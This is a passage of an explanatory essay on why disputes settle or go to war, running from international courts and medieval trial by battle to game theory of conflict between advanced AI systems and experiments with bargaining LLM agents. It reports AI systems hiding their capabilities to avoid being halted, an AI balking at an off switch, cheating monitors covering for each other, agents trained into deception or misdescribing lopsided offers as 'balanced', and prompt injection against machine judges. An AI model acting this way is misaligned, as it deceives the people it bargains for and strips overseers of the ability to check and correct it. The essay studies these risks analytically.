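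That month Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, repeated that her government would not recognise any decision by the court and called for direct negotiations, as De La Cruz (2026) reported in *Venezuela reaffirms historic defense of Guayana Esequiba and disowns interference*. Guyana refused to negotiate and promised to abide by the ruling, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Guyana rules out talks with Venezuela over Essequibo* (2026).

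Guyana prefers to go to court, where it expects to win, while Venezuela prefers direct talks, where its much larger army would count for more. Guyana already governs Essequibo, so if it wins, Venezuela can comply by doing nothing. Compliance was harder for Nigeria, which the court ordered to give up land it held.

### Why compliance rates mislead

States usually choose which disputes to take to court, and they have little reason to choose ones in which they would defy the ruling. Suppose that in 100 disputes, the loser would obey a ruling in 40 and defy it in 60. If states take 36 of the 40 to court but only 4 of the 60, the compliance rate is 90%, although the court could resolve only 40% of the disputes. If the 36 would have settled anyway, the court has resolved no additional disputes. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom similarly argued in 1996 that states may comply with treaties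 so often because they mostly promise what they would have done anyway.

Voters in Belize and Guatemala approved sending their countries' border dispute to the ICJ, which will hear arguments in February and March 2027, according to *After Oral Arguments, When Will ICJ Judgment Come?* (Bennett, 2026). If both governments obey the ruling, they may do so partly because they were already willing to accept one. Venezuela's case is a harder test of whether governments obey a court that has no enforcer.

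Selection can also make a court look weaker than it is. As in domestic litigation, the easiest disputes may settle before anyone files a case, leaving the court with the hardest ones. Compliance rates don't count settlements the parties reached because they expected a ruling.

Comparing courts with other methods is more informative. Sara Mitchell and Paul Hensel found in 2007 that states were more likely to carry out settlements from arbitration or a court than ones they had negotiated on their own. But states also chose the method, so the comparison only reduces the selection problem.

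### Whether tribunals should be independent

Eric Posner and John Yoo argued in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* (2005) that tribunals work best when they depend on the states that use them. The Alabama tribunal was dependent in this sense, because the two governments created it for one dispute and agreed on its rules. Arbitrators who need both sides' consent have good reason to give a ruling that both can accept. In Posner and Yoo's view, such arbitrators help mainly by providing neutral information about the facts or the law. Permanent judges with compulsory jurisdiction can follow their own ideals or favour outsiders' interests, and states may respond by ignoring their rulings or abandoning the court.

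Posner and Yoo compared tribunals by how often states obeyed them, how often states used them, and how well the treaties behind them worked. They found no evidence that independent tribunals did better. They treated the European Court of Justice, which is independent and powerful, as an exception that depended on Europe's political integration.

Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter replied the same year in *Why States Create International Tribunals*. They objected that compliance and usage are poor measures of effectiveness, partly because of selection. For example, a tribunal that deters violations may have few cases. They also asked why governments keep creating independent tribunals if these don't work, and answered that a government's promise is more believable when the government doesn't control the judge. Under what they call "constrained independence", states can still limit judges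 through appointments or by changing or leaving the treaty.

The Appellate Body gives each side some support. The United States disabled it after deciding that its judges had exceeded their authority, much as Posner and Yoo would expect. But 132 members want it back, which suggests that they value judges whom no single government controls.

Posner and Yoo seem right that a tribunal takes a serious risk when it rules against a powerful state's interests. But an arbitrator who needs both sides' consent for each case can't solve a commitment problem, because a state that has grown stronger can refuse to go back to arbitration.

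### Trial by battle

English courts once used a small, regulated fight, called trial by battle, to decide who owned land. Leeson (2011) analyses the practice in *Trial by Battle*. Between the Norman Conquest and 1179, judges ordered a battle when they couldn't identify the rightful owner from the evidence. Claimants almost always used champions, often hired, who fought until one died or surrendered by saying "craven". If neither had won by the time the stars appeared, the current holder kept the land.

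Better champions cost more. In the thirteenth century, one abbot agreed to pay Henry of Fernberg £20, while the less impressive John of Smerill fought for £8, payable only if he won. Leeson argues that the procedure worked like an auction, because whoever valued the land more would spend more on champions and usually win.

In Leeson's model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If the land is worth 150 to the challenger and 100 to the holder, the challenger spends 36 and the holder spends 24, so the challenger wins 60% of the time. In an ordinary auction, the challenger would have to pay about 100. Leeson considers the lower spending an advantage because it gives whoever receives the money less reason to encourage false claims.

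Battle is worth 90 − 36 = 54 to the challenger and 40 − 24 = 16 to the holder. Before they hire champions, both would therefore do better if the holder kept the land and paid the challenger between 54 and 84. Most real disputes did settle. Slate's *The Economics of Westeros* (2014) gives Leeson's estimate of the share that settled as between two-thirds and 80%. Even a late settlement could save money. Fernberg's contract, for example, paid him in three instalments, the last only after he had struck a blow in the fight.

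A rich claimant could win by outspending a poorer one with a better claim. The courts seem to have limited this by barring battles between people of very different status.

Trial by battle also had an enforcer. After the fight, the king ordered his sheriff to give the land to the winner, and few losers could have resisted. Leeson distinguishes trial by battle from single combat between representatives of two enemy armies, which was a way to reduce the losses of war. After such combat, the losing side still had an army and could fight on.

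## Whether advanced AI systems would settle or fight

If two AI systems had no authority above them, whichever lost a ruling could still fight, just as an army could after its champion lost a single combat. Some people who write about AI safety expect highly capable systems to settle anyway, while others think capability removes only some of the obstacles to settlement. No advanced AI systems have yet had to choose between a settlement and a war, so both groups rely mainly on game theory and the history of human conflict.

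### The argument for settlement

Suppose systems A and B dispute resources worth 100. A has a 40% chance of winning a fight, and each would use up resources worth 10 in fighting. As in the running case, both would prefer any division that gives A between 30 and 50 to a fight. Optimists argue that sufficiently rational systems would agree on the likely result of a fight and divide the resources accordingly. If they couldn't agree, they could commit beforehand to settle the whole dispute by the result of a simulated fight, or of a real fight over 1% of the resources.

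The two systems could make the deal hold by merging. They would negotiate the design of a joint successor, build it where both could watch, gradually hand over their resources to it and then shut down. The successor would pursue both sets of goals, giving more weight to those of the side more likely to win a fight.

Optimists make a similar argument about states that use AI. A state that disarms has to trust its neighbours' promises, which nobody can enforce. Governments enforce contracts between their citizens, and the American states created a government over themselves, but rival powers have never trusted a global institution with enough force to bind them. An AI in control of weapons might enforce agreements between them if its designers could guarantee that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The guarantee would only have to be good enough for leaders to prefer the deal to a preventive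 war, or to falling hopelessly behind a rival within months.

Such a peace could still be bad. The terms would reflect who held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could take nearly everything and make the arrangement permanent.

### The argument that fighting remains possible

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, has published the most detailed sceptical case. In it, Clifton accepts that advanced systems may be much better than people at making binding promises and proving facts, but gives several reasons they might still fight. Building a more transparent successor could take so long that a rival gains a decisive lead in the meantime. Systems may also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves. And some may be so complex that an opponent could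 learn how willing they are to fight only by running simulations that need a lot of computing power.

Partial progress could even make things worse. A system that becomes better at making its threats believable has more reason to make them.

Some systems might also want to fight. If training rewards a system for beating its opponents rather than for doing well, it may become spiteful. Spite narrows the bargaining range. If A and B each valued the other's losses as much as their own gains, they would both accept only one division, 40 for A and 60 for B.

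Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same theory to conflict between AI systems and people. Goldstein limits the argument to systems with roughly human-level power, since much stronger ones might have little to lose by fighting. He expects settlement with these systems to be unusually hard, because people can't measure what AI systems can do and the balance of power may change suddenly.

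### Would their forecasts agree?

Copies of one AI model, or models trained on similar data, would probably start with similar priors and make similar mistakes, so their forecasts might conflict less often than those of human litigants. In the Priest-Klein model of litigation, opponents who make identical errors don't go to trial. The comparison with human litigants is an inference from that model, and it wouldn't hold if the AI systems' owners gave them different information.

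People and AI systems have less in common. Each side's odds of winning a war would be hard to estimate because, as Goldstein points out, a score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of winning, the fighting might be largely digital, and neither side could look back on earlier wars of this kind. Two equally uncertain sides can still settle, but Goldstein adds that people and AI systems may analyse the same evidence differently, that people may be too sure of winning, and that bluffing works better when the truth is so uncertain.

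An AI system might also pretend to be weak. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models people who would halt the development of any AI they knew to be highly capable. If hiding abilities is easy enough and highly capable systems aren't too common, every highly capable system hides its abilities, including those that share human goals. People can then learn little about a system's strength from a poor test result, and nothing about its goals from the concealment. Researchers have already made language models deliberately underperform on capability tests, which is some evidence that such concealment is possible but doesn't show that a system would choose it in a conflict.

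A binding simulation could help even if the two sides disagree about the odds. If A puts its chance of winning at 70% and B puts A's chance at 45%, no division satisfies both. But each expects to end up 10 better off with a free simulation than with a fight. Both therefore prefer the simulation, provided each believes that the simulation matches the real fight and that the loser will obey the result.

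The difficulty is agreeing on the simulator. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, asks how opponents could choose a model of the war without starting a new dispute over the model. Any assumption that moved A's simulated odds by 5 points would help one side and hurt the other by the same amount. Litigants can check a legal forecaster against thousands of past verdicts, but nobody has a record of past AI wars to check a simulator against.

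### What inspection could reveal

Opponents might give each other their AI models' weights, the numbers set by training that determine how a model responds. This would disclose far more than any court can order in discovery, but an inspector couldn't tell how a system will behave just by reading its weights. Even its developers often can't predict what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. The inspector could learn more by running a copy through many simulated crises, unless the copy recognised the test and behaved differently.

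Even an AI system that fully understood another's program might not be able to predict what the other would do. Clifton imagines two robots that have read each other's code and must each press a button to cooperate or defect. Unless each can verify that the code it read controls the other's finger, it can't be sure which button the other will press.

The inspector also has to know that no other system exists elsewhere. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that AI will give it overwhelming power. Rivals would need evidence that the systems they knew about were safe and that no secret ones existed, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Someone with access to the weights can also cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, so one inspection wouldn't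 be enough.

Optimists have a good reply to part of this, which is that an inspection may not need to be precise. In the screening example, a forecast prevented every trial once it placed each case within a range as wide as the two sides' combined costs. Here, it might be enough for an inspection to narrow A's chance of winning to a range of 20 percentage points, or 60 points if a fight cost each side 30.

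Inspection can also give away the secret that made a system strong. Optimists suggest that B could promise A a larger share if a check confirmed A's hidden advantage. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem shows that such conditional disclosure can work in principle, but A has to trust the check and the promise before it reveals anything. Distrust deep enough to cause a war might also prevent the two from agreeing on how to exchange information.

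### Promises under fast growth

The third group of explanations covers disputes that don't settle even when both sides know the facts. AI would change the commitment problem most, and could ease or worsen it. A joint successor might be able to keep a promise that no human government could. But a system that is rapidly becoming stronger has more to gain by breaking its promises.

Suppose the disputed resources yield 100 a year, war would cost each side 10 a year, and A's chance of winning will rise next year from 40% to 80%. War will then be worth 70 a year to A instead of 30. By Powell's test, a patient B would rather fight now, because the value of war to A will rise by 40 a year, while peace saves the two sides only 20 a year in total.

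If the same growth came in four steps, with a new deal after each, A's prospects would improve by only 10 at a time and B would have no reason to attack. AI systems may be able to renegotiate very quickly, so fast growth needn't lead to war if it is smooth and visible. Goldstein is concerned about sudden growth. AI models have sometimes gained abilities abruptly as developers trained them with more computing power, and systems that improve themselves could advance even faster. Goldstein's evidence that sudden shifts cause wars comes from conflicts between states, such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

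A could try to reassure B by placing assets in escrow that it would forfeit if it broke the deal. If the deal gives A 40 a year and war will soon be worth 70, the assets would have to yield at least 30 a year, which is three-quarters of A's income. If growth also made the resources ten times as productive, A could gain 660 a year by fighting, and it would not have owned enough beforehand to pledge against that gain. Patell and Guest raise this problem for the United States, and add that a country's intentions can change once it has the power to act on them. They think the United States would struggle to make a credible commitment if rivals were certain that it was about to gain overwhelming power, but that a commitment would be more feasible if they were unsure.

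An AI system may also build its own replacement. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. They consider this very hard to achieve, and they think it would be dangerous if it worked, because it could make a badly chosen rule permanent and stop people from correcting the system.

Some bargains would change the balance of power. An AI system that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute with people, like a country that gives up a mountain pass. If people let the system improve itself, they would weaken their own position. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise in either case.

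Even a promise that is kept may leave the weaker side badly off. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to get their help or to avoid the harm they can do. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would give them at most 10% of the resources for their help. If people needed 15% to be as well off as before AI existed, they would also have to be able to destroy more than 5% of its potential output. Mohseni assumes that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

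*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes a remedy: letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that people and AI systems both gain from trade. One of the paper's two authors accepts that this trade might one day stop benefiting both sides.

### Demands that clash

Two systems can know all the facts, keep every promise and still fight because they committed to their demands too early. Suppose A and B can each commit to a demand before seeing the other's, and avoiding a fight saves them 20 in total. A moderate system will split the 20 equally with another moderate system, but will accept 2 from a firm one, which insists on 18. If both are firm, their demands add up to more than 20 and they fight.

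| | B is moderate | B is firm |
|---|---|---|
| A is moderate | each gains 10 | A gains 2, B gains 18 |
| A is firm | A gains 18, B gains 2 | they fight and gain nothing |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other has to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. Each system therefore has an incentive to commit first, which Clifton warns could lead to a "commitment race".

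If neither system can see what the other has done, one equilibrium has each being firm 80% of the time. They then fight 64% of the time, and each gains an average of 3.6 instead of 10. In two other equilibria, one system is firm and the other gives way, but the game doesn't determine which system is firm. In the first equilibrium, both are firm less often when fighting costs more. If fighting cost each side 20 and the possible divisions stayed the same, each would be firm 40% of the time and they would fight 16% of the time.

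Transparency could make settlement more or less likely. A system that can see its rival building a commitment device may be able to object in time. But a commitment influences a rival only if the rival can see it, so transparency also makes early commitments more attractive.

Clifton suggests more careful commitments. A could commit to fight only if B rejected a reasonable division, such as 40–60. Each would gain 10 from that division, instead of the 3.6 they would otherwise expect. The plan fails if A and B have committed to different ideas of what is reasonable, so Clifton also suggests a fallback negotiation for commitments that clash.

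Another safeguard is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to the rules that leaves nobody worse off however the game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) traces the idea to people who send delegates to play for them and don't know how likely each outcome is. Suppose two owners tell their AI systems to bargain as before, but to replace any fight with a binding simulation that the systems treat as being just as bad. If the demands clash, each owner saves 10 on average, and otherwise nothing changes. If the systems saw no harm in the simulation, they would always be firm, and an owner who had expected the other side to give way would reject the plan.

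Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study players who can make joint commitments but disagree about what would happen without them. The players agree which real actions will follow from each result of a harmless game with the same strategic structure as the original, and then play the harmless game. The paper also considers players who can destroy value, pay each other or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. Its results are about idealised players and don't show that real AI systems would adopt such agreements before making dangerous commitments.

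### What an AI tribunal would need

A tribunal would need a forecaster that both sides trust. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that advanced AI could act as a "mutually trusted arbiter" for questions that are otherwise hard to resolve. Like human litigants, the parties would probably find it easier to choose a forecaster before they had a dispute. They could also test the forecaster on small conflicts whose results both could observe, though success there might not carry over to a large war.

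The tribunal would also have to receive secrets without leaking them. It might inspect both systems in a sealed environment and release only its recommended terms. Silence can reveal as much here as in a lawsuit. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an informed AI leaves a defender worse off because the AI can't credibly promise to stay silent. The tribunal therefore has to commit in advance to what it will disclose.

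A penalty for refusing fair offers could prevent clashing demands. *Coercive Cooperation* uses its title phrase to mean pressure that pushes an adversary towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. In the game above, suppose the tribunal declares an equal split of the savings fair and imposes a penalty of 9 on any firm system. Being firm against a moderate opponent now gains 9 instead of 18, which is less than the 10 from being moderate. Against a firm opponent, being firm loses 9, while being moderate gains 2. Each system therefore does best by being moderate, whatever the other does. But if the tribunal misjudged the odds, it could punish a system for refusing a bad deal.

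That penalty requires an enforcer. A ruling within the bargaining range can hold without one while the balance of power is stable, but fast-growing systems are unlikely to stay in balance. The enforcer would need control over something neither side can do without, such as weapons or computing power, and would have to keep that control as both sides became stronger. Mohseni argues that the parties should set up such arrangements early, because the terms of any later arrangement will reflect the AI's greater power.

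An enforcer strong enough to bind both sides could also exploit them. Mohseni observes that binding institutions "move the alignment question to the enforcer", so the parties would have to establish that the enforcer was aligned, which they couldn't do for each other. If they built the enforcer together, either might hide a flaw in it that would later favour itself.

Drawing monitors from the systems they monitor is also risky. Suppose honest systems give up 20% of their resources to people and cheats give up nothing. Monitors catch 80% of cheats and take half of what each has, so a cheat loses 40% on average and would do better to be honest. But if cheats are also among the monitors and never report each other, the detection rate falls as their share of the population grows. Once more than half of the systems are cheats, a cheat loses less than 20% on average and does better than an honest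 system. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Whom a ruling would bind

Human courts bind people and companies, mostly by threatening their property. If an AI system acts for a company, a tribunal could fine the company when the system breaks an agreement. But the company's promise doesn't guarantee the system's behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that even if a principal commits to fair dealing, whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it during the negotiation.

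If an agreement binds only the AI system, its owner could get around it by retraining the system or using another one. If two companies' systems agreed to divide a market, for example, one company could then replace its system with a model that never made the promise. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cover the company and every later system that acts for it.

A system that acts for itself has no owner for a court to fine. To enforce a settlement, the court would have to take something the system values or build a commitment to the settlement into the system. A built-in commitment would last only until a change to the system's code removed it.

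## How AI agents bargain and how their disputes are judged today

Today's AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act, mostly work for people or companies that a court can fine. They already bargain for these owners. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in December 2025, Anthropic let agents built on its Claude models trade on behalf of about seventy people. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the people then handed over the goods.

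### Agents against a theoretical benchmark

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a seller makes goods for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), and the seller considers the two equally likely. For up to ten rounds, the buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. Each side values a profit less with every round, and both know the rates at which this happens. If they never agree, both get nothing.

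Liang and Xu compared the agents with an equilibrium in which each side plays its best strategy and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. The figures below come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model faced a copy of itself.

| | Agents | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of the possible profit, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
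| Share of the possible profit after the cost of delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |
| Buyer's share when the buyer is much less patient | 40.2% | about 13% |
| Buyer's share when the seller is much less patient | 70.9% | about 91% |

The agents nearly always agreed, but they took more than twice as long as the equilibrium predicts and divided the profit more evenly. Part of the delay came from poor screening. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between low and high demand, instead of an offer that would separate the two kinds of buyer. Some high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand, as theory predicts, but they bluffed least when they were impatient, although theory predicts the most bluffing then.

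The split of the profit also depended on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got an average of 70% of the profit with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. When the companies' top models bargained with each other, Google's got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, while Alibaba's got 27% as a seller. A settlement between two AI agents could therefore depend on which companies made them as well as on the strength of the case.

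The high agreement rate doesn't show that these agents would settle lawsuits. An agent that refused every deal got nothing, but the plaintiff in the running case can expect 30 from a trial even without a settlement. The penalty for delay was also only a number in the agents' instructions, since a round takes seconds.

### More information, harder bargaining

If private information causes trials, disclosing it should help prevent them. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including recent ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price, each knowing its own value or cost. The researchers tell them either only whether a profitable price exists or the other side's exact value or cost.

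With a limit of four messages, exact figures raised the agreement rate between copies of GPT-5.1 from 70% to 93% but made the deals much less equal. On a scale where an even split scores 1, the average fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (roughly a 94–6 split). When the rules allowed only one offer, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97% of the gains if they made the offer and less than 1% if the buyer made it. The basic model of settlement predicts the same advantage for whoever makes a final offer. Longer talks helped several models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's average score with exact figures rose from 0.24 with two messages to 0.92 with six.

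Disclosure did more harm in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously, without talking. When agents were told everyone's exact values and costs instead of only their ranking, sellers asked for more and most models' buyers offered less, so many trades that would have benefited both sides didn't happen. Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95% of the possible gains with rankings and 64% with exact figures. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5 fell only from 94% to 92%. More capable agents don't necessarily avoid making incompatible demands, a concern for people who study conflict between advanced systems.

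Agents can also miss a deal through poor reasoning. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represent a group. One representative proposes a plan, and unless all three vote for it, every group gets a fallback payment. In one game, the fallback paid the groups 41, 42 and 42. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60, more than the fallback for every group. The proposer instead offered a plan that paid 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative vetoed it.

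The proposer had access to every payoff and the three-vote requirement, yet it offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Showing it how many groups would gain from each plan raised this to 31, but picking plans at random would have produced about 30. Neither private information nor conflicting forecasts of a verdict can explain these failures, though a stronger model might avoid them.

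Training can also make agents less honest. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that rewarding agents for their bargaining gains during reinforcement learning made them deceptive under several training set-ups. Owners who want better deals have a reason to train agents this way, and opponents who know this will want evidence they can check.

### People bargaining with an AI

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 participants at the University of Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. With each refusal, the first player's points keep 60% of their value and the second player's keep 40%.

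Purely selfish players would immediately agree to give the first player 84 and the second 16. The first player could keep all 100 at the last stage, so it would reject anything below 60 at the second stage. The second player could then keep at most 40, which is worth only 16 after the delay, so it should accept an opening offer of 16.

Almost nobody offered so little. On average, people offered 41.7 to other people and 38.2 to the AI, while the AI offered exactly 40 in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Most games ended with the first offer. About 8% of games between two people ended without agreement, compared with 2% of games between a person and the AI. People accepted about 86% of opening offers below 50, whether a person or the AI made them. When the AI's earnings could affect another participant's pay, they accepted 98%.

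GPT-5.4 also refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases its own counteroffer would have left it with less money than the offer it had refused. Human litigants sometimes reject offers they think are unfair, and a model that learned from human writing may behave similarly.

### Agents that can attack

In most bargaining experiments, agents that fail to reach a deal get nothing. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) instead studies agents that can start a war. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends once either attacks. An agent's payoff is highest if it attacks alone, lower if neither attacks, lower still if both attack, and lowest if only the other attacks.

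Chupilkin ran 80 games of each version with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the basic version, 65% of the games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. With three agents, 81% did. When the agents knew that the game would last ten periods, every game ended in war. Attacking is best in the last period because nothing follows it, so each agent has a reason to attack in the period before, and so on back to the start. Letting the agents send public messages lowered the share of games ending in war to 42.5%, although their promises were not binding.

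These agents could not offer each other terms, and each could gain by striking first, so the experiment is closer to the commitment problem than to a failed settlement. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises in which models tried to deceive their opponents and GPT-5.2 tried to limit its targets even as it escalated to strategic nuclear war. A more direct test of settlement would give two agents the running case and replace the trial with a random draw.

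### How a dispute between agents would be judged

Suppose a client's agent hires a developer's agent for $2,000 and then complains that the work never arrived. A judge would first need a reliable record. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each agent signs its records with a secret key. Software groups the records into batches of 128 and stores a short code for each batch on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. If someone later changed a record, its batch would no longer match the code. But a signature shows only who made a record, so an agent can still sign a false one.

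If a dispute arises, software outside the blockchain retrieves the records and checks them against fixed rules, such as a ban on using unauthorised tools. A program on the blockchain then carries out the penalty, such as taking an agent's deposit or barring it from future work. In the laboratory, the system typically stored a full batch of records in under 0.2 seconds, but this figure does not measure how quickly or fairly it would decide a contested case.

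Fixed rules don't help much if the two sides disagree about whether the work was good enough. *Accord* (2026) would leave that question to jurors who put down deposits. The client's 2,000 is held in escrow, and filing the dispute costs 20, of which 15 goes towards paying three jurors. Jurors who vote for the final ruling share the fee and part of the deposits of those who didn't. Each juror therefore has a reason to vote as the others probably will, and the designers hope that most jurors will expect the others to vote truthfully. If nobody appeals within 72 hours, the escrow program pays the winner.

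This also makes the system vulnerable to bribery. A party that bribes two of the three jurors controls the majority, so unless someone appeals, those jurors collect their fees as well as the bribes. *Accord* accepts that anyone who spends enough can control a ruling, and it tells users to file only disputes worth less than that amount.

The filing fees are only 1% of the sum in dispute, and fees this low could make settlement rarer, as cheaper trials do. If total trial costs in the screening example fell from 20 to 1, the share of cases that go to trial would rise from 50% to 97.5%.

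Another approach is to let an AI agent inspect the work and release the money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes such an evaluator in a system from Virtuals Protocol, a blockchain platform for AI agents. It warns that a seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly control it or flood the pool of evaluators with its own. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes replacing the judge with a program that releases payment once it has checked a mathematical proof that the work is complete. This suits some computing tasks but not a disputed design or report.

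Other schemes refer disputes to a panel, which may be made up of people. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), Ruan, who works for a foundation with its own digital token, proposes a panel of three people with 72 hours to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a period for challenges and a panel of human experts or AI agents. It also suggests that owners split a job until they can check each part, which should prevent some disputes.

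Companies can agree on a procedure before their agents meet. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during the talks. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period, or a rule that both agents confirm the terms and their authority before committing, could have caught the mistake.

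Most of these schemes are still proposals. Hu and colleagues built a laboratory prototype, Ruan offers a design with an invented case, and the worked dispute in *Accord* uses example figures. Escrow with an evaluator agent seems closest to commercial use. Parties to a dispute over a blockchain contract can also turn to human arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association announced a specialist panel for these disputes in July 2026 (*AAA® Launches Web3 Panel for Blockchain, Smart Contract and Digital Asset Disputes*).

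### Machine arbitrators of human disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, announced an AI arbitrator in September 2025, starting with construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and can change before it becomes final. A person therefore remains responsible for the decision, though a busy reviewer may approve a fluent draft too readily.

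Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses an apparently novel Canadian court decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator relied too much on AI. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases.

An informal test suggests that language models can at least propose plausible settlements. In *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post from about May 2025, the author gave a model the files of twelve real disputes. The model summarised each case, estimated the odds of each outcome at trial and calculated a settlement, which was always within 10% of the sum the parties had agreed on. But the author refined the prompts during testing and was developing an AI dispute service. All twelve disputes had also settled, so the test doesn't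 show how the model would handle those that don't. The author doubted that people would trust the model's figure, and suggested starting with construction decisions that bind the parties only until a court or arbitrator overturns them.

### Consistency and manipulation

Language models can be very consistent when the question is simple. Liang and Xu had two models from different companies read 300 of their negotiations. The models always agreed on whether the agents had reached a deal, and differed on the payment in only one of 276 deals. Language models are less consistent when classification requires more judgment. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted topics from a social network for AI agents into four categories. When they repeated the task with reworded instructions that meant the same thing, about one answer in ten changed.

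Two sides can still settle when the judge is somewhat inconsistent, as long as they agree on the odds of each verdict. Manipulation is a bigger problem, because a party that can manipulate the judge has a reason to refuse fair offers.

A machine judge can be manipulated because it has to read what the parties write. Attackers can hide instructions in a document, which the model then treats as commands, a technique known as prompt injection. Ruan cites a benchmark in which attacks that combined several methods succeeded 84% of the time across ten kinds of task. Those attacks targeted agents carrying out tasks rather than judges, and newer models may resist them better, but a party to a large dispute would have a strong reason to try them.

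Ordinary persuasion is a danger too. In one negotiation described by Erdogan and colleagues, GPT-5.1 called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27% to 93%. The other agent objected and got a fairer deal. A judge would also have to check such claims against the figures. The judge may do better with a specialised tool than with a general model. Hu and colleagues' system for detecting misbehaviour scored 15% higher on average than a method that used GPT-4o as the judge.

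### From small disputes to stronger systems

Evidence from small disputes is most useful for separating mistakes from hard bargaining. When copies of the same model bargained in Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in 19% of negotiations and the strongest never did. In 1,440 negotiations between different companies' top models, only three deals lost money for one side. Stronger systems will probably make fewer such mistakes, but their losses from hard bargaining will not necessarily shrink. In the auction, Claude Opus 5.5 lost more from clashing prices than Claude Sonnet 5 did.

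Even that comparison depends on the preferences the researchers gave the agents. The patience levels in Liang and Xu's instructions accounted for 90% of the differences in division that their design could explain, while the models' capability accounted for only 8%. A system with its own goals might bargain differently from one that follows a prompt.

The stakes were also tiny. The deals in Anthropic's market averaged about $22, and participants in Osaka earned about 2,300 yen (roughly $15). Nobody would bother to bribe jurors over sums this small, but someone might in a dispute over a data centre.

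The losers also had little chance to resist. An escrow program can pay the winner without the loser's consent because it already holds the money, but it can't seize anything else. *The Agent Economy* argues that agents need such programs because nobody can sue an agent, but a court can usually hold the agent's owner responsible. An agent with no accountable owner could ignore any part of a ruling that its deposit didn't cover.
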